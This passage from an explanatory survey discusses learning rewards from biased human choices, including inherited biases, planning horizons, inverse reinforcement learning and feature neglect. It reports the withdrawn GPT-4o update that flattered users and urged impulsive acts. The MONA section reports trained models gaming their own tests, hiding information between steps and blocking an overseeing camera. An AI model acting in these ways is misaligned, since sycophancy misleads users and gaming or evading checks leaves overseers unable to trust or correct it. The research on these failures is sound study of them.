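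*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) linked cognitive biases to the tuning that follows pretraining, but a follow-up paper, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), points to pretraining instead. The follow-up used two models whose biases had changed in different ways during tuning. One measure of bias, which runs from −1 to 1, tracks how much the believability of a conclusion affects whether an argument seems valid. On this measure, tuning had moved one model from −0.03 to 0.50 and the other from 0.04 to −0.32. The researchers then tuned each model on the other's data, three times with different random settings, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data.

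That experiment swapped sets of instructions and example answers, so it didn't test rewards learned from comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewards by comparing ten reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama favored versions of "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The researchers also trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference was surprisingly durable.

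Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found something similar in how models balance honesty against kindness, for example when describing a friend's bad cake. They tuned models using all eight combinations of two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The balance changed most in the first quarter of training, but the base model seemed to affect the final balance more than the feedback or training method did.

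These findings weaken the argument that a biased chatbot must have had biased raters. The chatbot may instead have learned the bias by imitating its pretraining text, much of which people wrote. In that case, the bias doesn't come from misreading people's choices, so a more accurate model of the raters would not remove it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

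One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI writes that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

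This fits the mechanism of inherited error quite well. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises their bad business plan, then regret acting on it months later. This is the same mistake the boiler owner makes by looking only one year ahead. If the learner treats the thumbs-up as a judgement of everything that follows from the answer, it will overestimate the value of praise.

But OpenAI's update also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data, and the company's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't report in its account the effect of removing only the thumbs-up signal, which would be the most informative test. The company also wrote the account itself, within days of withdrawing the update.

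OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the model to a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the system, and the results were positive. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to release the model. A trial that relies on the same kind of immediate approval as the training can't reliably detect that users approve of the wrong things.

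Some users may also have known they were being flattered and enjoyed it. Their thumbs-up would then reflect a real preference, though perhaps one they wouldn't want a system to satisfy in every conversation.

### Fitting a model to human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. Centaur learns directly from the choices people made in psychology experiments, whereas chatbots learn from what people think of answers. Its developers wanted one model that covers many kinds of behaviour, unlike prospect theory, which describes how people choose but not how they learn, plan or explore. They fine-tuned a version of Llama on data from 160 experiments.

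Researchers disagree about how well Centaur reproduces human behaviour. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data from models like Centaur are often difficult to distinguish from human data, but that scientists must keep checking them against people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks and found that it predicted people's choices accurately, but when it made a whole series of choices itself, its behaviour differed systematically from theirs.

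A model can predict a person's next choice well but behave unlike people when it acts alone, because it usually predicts each choice from the person's earlier ones. If people repeat their last choice 90% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time. But if it has to act alone, it will repeat its first choice forever, which no person in the experiment did. Accuracy on single steps is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how people behave over a sequence.

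*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think and could fit almost any data with regular patterns. It therefore calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. On this view, Centaur might predict that people will overpay for insurance without representing the misjudged risk that leads them to do so.

Even if Centaur reproduced human biases perfectly, those biases would not be its objectives in the sense that matters for reward inference. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, so it succeeds when it correctly predicts a human mistake. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make the related point that language models can look irrational because people judge them by a standard they were not trained to meet.

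The way developers use the predictions matters more. If 60% of people in some situation buy overpriced insurance, a simulator should buy it 60% of the time. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur this way, to simulate 25 participants for each experiment its system designs. The researchers want to explain human behaviour, so the results should include human errors. But if a developer used Centaur's probabilities as a reward and had another system maximise them, that system would pursue the human error as a goal and buy the overpriced insurance every time.

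### Prospect theory as a training method

Some developers have deliberately built a human bias into training. In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after the founders of prospect theory. KTO needs only a label for whether a single answer is good or bad, while most methods at the time needed raters to compare two answers. It treats good answers as gains and bad ones as losses relative to a reference point, and the larger a gain or loss already is, the less any further increase counts. Developers can also give bad answers more weight than good ones, which resembles loss aversion.

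Unlike the prospect-theory learner that Tung and colleagues tested, KTO does not estimate anyone's distortions. It uses a curve like the one for perceived value to decide how much each label should change the model, and it leaves out probability weighting. A chatbot trained with KTO therefore need not give loss-averse financial advice. KTO also cannot detect errors in the labels. Horter and colleagues count it among the efforts to model distortions in feedback, but it would not help their learner identify the wrong answer to the Linda problem.

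### Clicks and stated preferences

Recommender systems learn from choices that people make quickly and often, such as which posts they click on or reply to. In a 2025 study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter users' choices with what the same users said they wanted. They found that the platform's engagement-based ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side than a newest-first feed did. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

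As with Alice's trip past the doughnut shop, a person may reply to an infuriating post and still wish it had never appeared. A system that counts every reply as approval will show more such posts. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, they found less anger and hostility. But stated preferences are an imperfect standard too, because ranking by them may show people more posts they already agree with, and some users may have given the answer they thought they ought to give.

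People can also change their choices because they know a system is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Participants who were told that their responses would train an AI system rejected more unfair offers, though each rejection cost them money. Some of this behaviour persisted in a later session, when they were no longer training anything.

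Those participants seem to have been willing to pay to teach the system fairness, so they may not have made any error. But a learner that assumes they cared only about the offer in front of them would overestimate how much they dislike unfair offers in ordinary life. Raters paid to train chatbots always know that a system is learning from them, so the same problem could affect their answers.

### One answer at a time

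A conversation with a chatbot can be described as an MDP. The state is everything written so far, an action is the chatbot's next answer, and the user's reply leads to a new state. But nearly all of this evidence concerns judgements of a single answer.

Horter and colleagues include the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy, which both concern sequences of events, but each of their questions asks for only one choice. In some of Shapira and colleagues' tests, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer, and the researchers score only the reply to that challenge. Bharadwaj and colleagues used single questions in English and say longer conversations could be especially revealing for sycophancy. Centaur's critics tested sequences of choices, but they examined how well Centaur imitates people, not what it would pursue.

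The GPT-4o update and Twitter's ranking are the closest to multi-step decisions, because in both cases people's immediate response may differ from how they feel later. Neither case shows how far ahead users were looking, or what they expected a thumbs-up or a reply to lead to. A company could study the effect of timing by asking the same users to rate an answer immediately and again a month later, then using each set of ratings to train a separate reward model and chatbot. If it kept everything else the same, any consistent difference between the two chatbots would come from when the ratings were given.

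## Studies of shorter horizons and simpler states

Lee and colleagues suggest that a short horizon may reduce the influence of human irrationality. This could mean the horizon of the decisions a designer asks people to make, the horizon a learner attributes to those people, or the horizon over which the finished system plans. Readers could easily mistake a result about one of these for evidence about another.

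Suppose a boiler owner would mind a breakdown as much as losing $4,000, but she looks only one year ahead and skips the $100 service. A learner that assumes she looks two years ahead will wrongly infer that she minds a breakdown less than losing $2,000. If the learner assumes a one-year horizon, it avoids this mistake, because someone looking one year ahead would skip the service however much she minded breakdowns. The learner then needs other evidence of how much she minds them. If the designer shortens the system's own horizon to one year, the system will skip every service, whatever it has learned about her. If the designer asks her only about immediate payments, such as whether she would rather lose $100 or $200 today, she will answer correctly, but her answers will not show how much she minds breakdowns.

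"Simpler states" is also ambiguous, because a designer can either give people less to think about or give the learner fewer features for explaining people's choices.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

The best-developed argument for a short horizon is about the system's own planning. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that is given the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. It picks the policy that scores best in the estimated model, so it tends to pick one whose score is inflated by errors in the estimates. A longer horizon gives it more policies to choose from and more chances to make this mistake.

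For example, suppose a service reduces the chance of a breakdown only from 10% to 9%. The service is then worth $40, so the owner should not pay $100 for it. A planner estimates both risks from ten boilers that had a service and ten that didn't. If the planner has a two-year horizon, it pays for the service whenever fewer of the serviced boilers broke down, which happens in 37% of samples. A planner with a one-year horizon never pays, so it is always right in this case.

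But if the service reduces the risk to 5%, as in the original example, the one-year planner is always wrong and loses $100 each time. The two-year planner, with the same ten boilers of each kind, is wrong in about 52% of samples. A short horizon is therefore better when data are poor only if the consequences it ignores would not have changed the decision.

Jiang and colleagues prove a general bound on the loss. Let γ_eval be the discount factor that really applies, γ the lower one used for planning, and R_max the largest reward. With n observations of every action in every state, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

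R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2 · R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(ln(2 · S · A · N / δ) / 2n)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. N is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the cost of trusting inaccurate estimates, and it grows with γ.

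N grows with γ as well. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal (if there are no ties), while at γ close to one, nearly any policy can be optimal. Raising γ never rules out a policy that was possible at a lower value, because we can offset the increase by adding a fixed chance at each step that the state stays the same.

The table gives the bound for ten states, two actions, a largest reward of 1, γ_eval = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. For every γ above zero, it uses the largest possible N, 1,024.

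| γ used for planning | n = 100 | n = 2,500 | n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 18.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 52.2 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

The best γ in the table rises from 0 to 0.8 to 0.9 as the data increase. The guarantees are weak, since no policy can lose more than 10 here, but the experiments followed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and estimated each model from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. The best γ for planning averaged no more than about 0.65, and it rose with the number of runs. Similarly, they found that an intermediate planning depth worked best when the model was accurate but the planner had time to explore only some of the possible futures. The best depth increased with the number of futures the planner could explore.

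If both the model and the planning are exact, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is less computation, and the resulting plan may be worse. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit how much worse it can be.

Sampling errors shrink as data accumulate, but human misjudgements may not. The 2015 proof can be adapted to a lasting error. If the transition probabilities that a planner uses are always off by up to ε, adding up the absolute errors over all next states, the second term becomes

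R_max · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

With the numbers in the table and an ε of 0.2, the bound is 18 at the full horizon and 8.2 at γ = 0.7, so a shorter horizon gives some protection. With an ε of 0.06, roughly how far the cyclist misjudges a year's risk of theft, the bound is 5.4 at the full horizon and 6.2 at γ = 0.8. A short horizon is therefore more useful against large misjudgements than against small ones. This calculation also assumes that the planner has the right reward, which biased choices put in doubt.

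### When the reward is wrong

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to a learner that knows the transition probabilities but infers the reward from demonstrations. The learner uses one discount factor, γ, both to interpret the demonstrations and to plan. They recommend setting γ below the true discount factor, γ₀, when demonstrations are scarce.

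One step of their proof applies to any error in the reward, including one caused by human bias. If the inferred reward is off by at most η, the loss is no more than

2η / (1 − γ) + R_max · (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

which we can rearrange as

R_max / (1 − γ₀) − (R_max − 2η) / (1 − γ)

If η is less than half of R_max, the bound gets smaller as γ rises, so the full horizon gives the best guarantee. If η is larger than that, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and is uninformative. So for a reward error of a fixed size, the formula never gives a reason to use a shorter horizon.

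Xu and colleagues' recommendation depends on the reward error itself growing with γ when there are few demonstrations. Their proof of this has a gap, because it bounds the error of whichever reward that fits the demonstrations is closest to the true one, but a learner may choose another that fits equally well and is much further away.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested two standard algorithms on four kinds of grid, with a true discount factor (γ) of 0.99. For every amount of data they tested, the best γ was below 0.99. They could also find a good γ without knowing the true one by learning from 80% of the demonstrated choices and checking which γ best predicted the other 20%.

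The demonstrators in these tests were simulated and optimal. Xu and colleagues counted an error in each state where the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator, so a perfect copy had no errors. With biased demonstrators, this method would select whichever horizon best reproduced their mistakes. It could well select a one-year horizon for the owner who skips every service.

### Inferring how far people look

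A designer who doesn't want to guess a person's horizon can try to infer it along with the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this for several people who want the same thing but discount the future differently.

Suppose two owners both mind a breakdown as much as losing $4,000. One discounts future costs to 90% of their size for each year of delay, and the other to 45%. The first will pay up to $180 for a service that reduces next year's risk of a breakdown by 5 percentage points, and the second will pay up to $90. An observer who sees only these limits can't tell whether the second owner is less patient or minds a breakdown half as much. If the owners can also pay now for the same reduction in risk two years away, their limits are $162 and about $40. The first owner's limit is 90% of what it was for next year and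 the second's is 45%, so the observer can work out both discount factors.

Yao and colleagues show that if a learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits everyone's behaviour, or one reward fits (apart from an added constant) but may be wrong. With more than two people, they found that a reward fitted only for a small range of discount factors. Observing people who differ in patience can therefore help rule out wrong discount factors. But the method assumes that everyone shares one reward and plans perfectly for their own discount factor, which excludes procrastinators like Alice in the doughnut example.

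A single discount factor also can't describe someone who looks further ahead in some situations than in others. To handle this case, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a learner that trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a rough learned estimate of the reward after that. The learner then finds the mixture of these policies that best matches what people did in each state.

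They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often people took the action that each method predicted as most likely, in episodes the method had not been trained on.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with an unlimited horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Reward with one fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
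| Reward with a depth that varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Reward with a depth that varies between states | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting the depth improved the predictions, and letting it vary with the state improved them further. Copying still predicted best.

The effect on the learned reward was much smaller. The rewards from the state-dependent and unlimited methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Repeated runs of the same method had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for overtaking. So changing the assumed foresight altered the reward only a little more than rerunning the training did. Agreement between the two learned rewards doesn't show that either matches what the participants wanted.

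The inferred depths are hard to interpret as a psychological trait. People whose depth varied more across states reported less anxiety, but this correlation (−0.30) was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how well people had played. More impulsive people shifted towards shallower planning near cars when crossing, though not significantly, and towards deeper planning when overtaking. The highway measure also changed a lot when the researchers repeated the training. They suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure, which should reduce their foresight.

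Assuming a limit on foresight can be useful for prediction even without these refinements. Kim, Jeong and colleagues cite the Google Maps project, in which a learner that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon. For reward inference, however, assuming that people have a short horizon helps only if they do. Otherwise, the learner can infer a strange preference from good planning, as with the careful saver who looks biased against losses. The methods also need more varied data or more computation. The state-dependent version takes at least four times as much processor time per round of training as the standard one.

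### Short clips and long judgements

Designers often limit the decisions people make by showing them short clips of behaviour, but people may still judge a clip by its regret, which depends partly on what could happen after the clip ends.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what a learner gets if it assumes summed reward and people actually use regret. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of the advantages of its moves, where the advantage of an action is

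A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. People who judge clips by regret prefer the one with the higher total advantage. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that people compare total rewards therefore learns advantages and treats them as rewards.

With two years to go, servicing the boiler has an advantage of 0 and skipping the service has an advantage of −100. These numbers already account for the chance of a $4,000 repair, so a system can choose the action with the highest number without planning ahead.

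Planning ahead with the same advantages can lead a system to choose badly. Adding a constant to every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the data don't determine that constant. Suppose a van in a delivery game, where every move subtracts 1 point, drives one move away from its goal and then returns. The move away has an advantage of −2 and the move back has an advantage of 0. If the learner happens to add 2 to every step, this detour earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, and the van can collect more points by driving back and forth forever than by arriving. The constant doesn't affect the choices of a system that looks only at the next step, so that system drives to the goal.

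Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistaken assumption does little harm if the designer prevents this kind of problem, and that acting on the learned numbers one step at a time is simpler and better. A short horizon works here because people have already done the long-term planning. If they planned badly, the numbers will include their errors. For an owner who thinks servicing does nothing, servicing has an advantage of −100, and the system will skip it just as she would.

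The numbers also apply only to the odds people had in mind. If a new boiler breaks down twice as often, the owner dislikes breakdowns as much as before, but all the advantages change. In this group's studies of regret, participants learned the rules of a game, so the results don't show how much worse people's answers get when they misjudge the odds.

### Limiting how far the system optimises

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use a short optimisation horizon on purpose in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They want to stop a system from using early steps to set up undeserved rewards later. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for everything that follows from it. MONA trains each action on

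immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the overseer approves actions that seem likely to have good results in the long run. The approval must come from the overseer's own foresight and not from watching how the plan turns out, because otherwise the system could again learn which plans lead to high scores for the wrong reasons.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its score depended on whether the program passed the tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA did not. In another, a model reviewed loan applications, and ordinary training taught it to pass hidden information from one step to the next. In a third, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes, while the agent trained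 with MONA pushed in one.

A MONA system will not learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its early steps as good. It can still exploit a faulty reward that it can get in a single step. The experiments used automated substitutes for human overseers, so they don't test the effect of human bias.

MONA moves the long-term judgement from the system to the person, so the system acts on the person's errors in that judgement. Suppose a boiler system follows the owner's own estimate of what a service will save her. If she overweights small risks and estimates $235, the system will pay $220 for a service worth only $200. If she thinks servicing does nothing, the system will never buy a service. A system trained on her approval can't correct either mistake, whereas one that knew the true odds and how much she minds a breakdown could correct both by planning two years ahead.

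Approval can, however, stop an inherited error from growing. At a 20% risk of theft, the learner that overvalued the cyclist's bicycle was willing to pay up to $510 for insurance. If it had needed her approval for each policy, it would have paid at most about $214, close to the expected loss of $200. But she would have to judge every new kind of decision herself, which a learned reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

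### Simplified states and missing features

People simplify states without a designer's help. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person chooses what to think about by weighing

value of the resulting plan − effort of keeping the details in mind

They tested this with mazes that had several obstacles. After planning a route, people were more aware of the obstacles the theory predicted they would need to consider, and less aware of the others. Ignoring an irrelevant obstacle is a sensible way to save effort. But a learner that assumes people considered the whole maze could wrongly infer what they want from a detail they never thought about, and they may well think about that detail when the maze changes.

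Neglect can also hide something that a person cares about. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and doesn't control its distance from a laptop. The learner can't tell from this whether she is indifferent to the laptop or forgot about it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends on

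Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ

where φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully she attends to it. The demonstrations reveal only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. Someone who cares ten times as much about the laptop but attends to it a tenth as carefully will produce the same behaviour.

In Merker and colleagues' method, a robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations, this usually recovered the reward faster than asking about random features.

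They also tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. The learned reward improved by about 2% of the possible range when the robot named the neglected feature. It got slightly worse when the robot asked for more demonstrations without an explanation, or first showed people how it would move. Part of the difference may come from the learning method, which assumed that people were attending mainly to the neglected feature when the robot had named it, but not in the other two cases. The researchers had also chosen that feature in advance and told participants about all four goals, so the robot never had to find a feature that people had neglected on their own. This is still the most direct evidence here that focusing people on fewer features can improve a learned reward.

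Merker and colleagues had a language model choose which features people would probably care about in simulations with eight features. The model could discard a fork or an apple before the robot asked any questions. Such a filter requires less data and less of people's attention, but it does harm if it removes a feature that affects their choices.

Suppose a cyclist dislikes heavy traffic as much as 10 extra minutes of riding and doesn't care about parks. In her town, every quiet route goes through a park and no busy route does, so she takes the park route whenever it adds less than 10 minutes. A learner whose only features are length and parks will infer that a park is worth 10 minutes to her.

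In another town, she can take a 10-minute ride along a quiet street or an 18-minute ride through a park and across a busy junction. The learner counts the park ride as 18 − 10 = 8 minutes and recommends it. To her, it is as bad as a ride of 18 + 10 = 28 minutes. She made no mistake in either town, so the learner's error comes entirely from the missing feature.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear regression that compares routes of equal length,

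inferred value of a park = true value of a park + value of quiet · (share of park routes that are quiet − share of other routes that are quiet)

If 90% of park routes and 30% of other routes are quiet, the park gets credit for 0 + 10 · 0.6 = 6 minutes. The noisily rational model behaves similarly, but the formula is then only approximate.

The same thing can happen when a designer removes a feature because it shouldn't matter. Suppose an advert with a picture of a thief makes the cyclist willing to pay $10 more for insurance, and insurers mostly use it to sell policies that also cover accidents. If the learner has no data on the advert, it will attribute part of the $10 to accident cover. The designer should keep the advert in the human model to help explain the cyclist's choices, but leave it out of the reward.

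### What uncertain decisions reveal

Removing chance from people's decisions would keep them from misjudging probabilities, but it would also remove useful evidence about their preferences. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell study single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack.

Let c be the harm of treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the harm of missing a heart attack. A doctor who minimises the expected harm treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she starts treating at 20%, c is 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

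If the tests always gave a certain answer, every sensible doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home. No number of these decisions could reveal c. With uncertain cases, a learner can find the probability at which the doctor switches. Laidlaw and Russell prove that it can estimate c to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, from

ln(2 / δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 370 decisions are enough to find c to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

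They extend the result to some doctors who make systematic mistakes. For example, a busy doctor may use only blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner is told which information she uses, it can still recover c with about the same amount of data. If it isn't told, it may still recover c under further conditions, but the number of decisions it needs can grow with 1/ε², so halving the error ε can take four times as many decisions.

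These decisions have one step and very few states, so the result doesn't contradict the general case for short, simple problems. It does count against limiting people to choices whose outcomes are certain, because such choices tend to leave the sizes of rewards undetermined.

However, Laidlaw and Russell assume that people minimise expected harm, and they leave prospect theory to later work. Probability weighting would change the doctor's threshold. With the 1992 function for losses and no value distortion, she treats when

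(p / (1 − p))^0.69 ≥ c / (1 − c)

where p is now the probability of a heart attack. If she really considers a missed heart attack four times as bad, she will start treating at about 12% instead of 20%. A learner that assumes she weights probabilities correctly will infer that she considers it about 7.5 times as bad.

The size of the error depends on the threshold. If she considered the two mistakes equally bad, she would switch at 50%, and this distortion would have no effect. The more unequal she considers them, the more the learner exaggerates the difference.

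A designer could measure the distortion by having the doctor make uncertain decisions whose costs are known. In a game where a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $4, a player who wants only to keep as much money as possible should raise the alarm when the probability that it is warranted reaches 20%. If the doctor raises it at 12%, the learner can work out the exponent of 0.69 and use it to correct for the distortion in her medical decisions, as long as she misjudges probabilities the same way at work as in the game.
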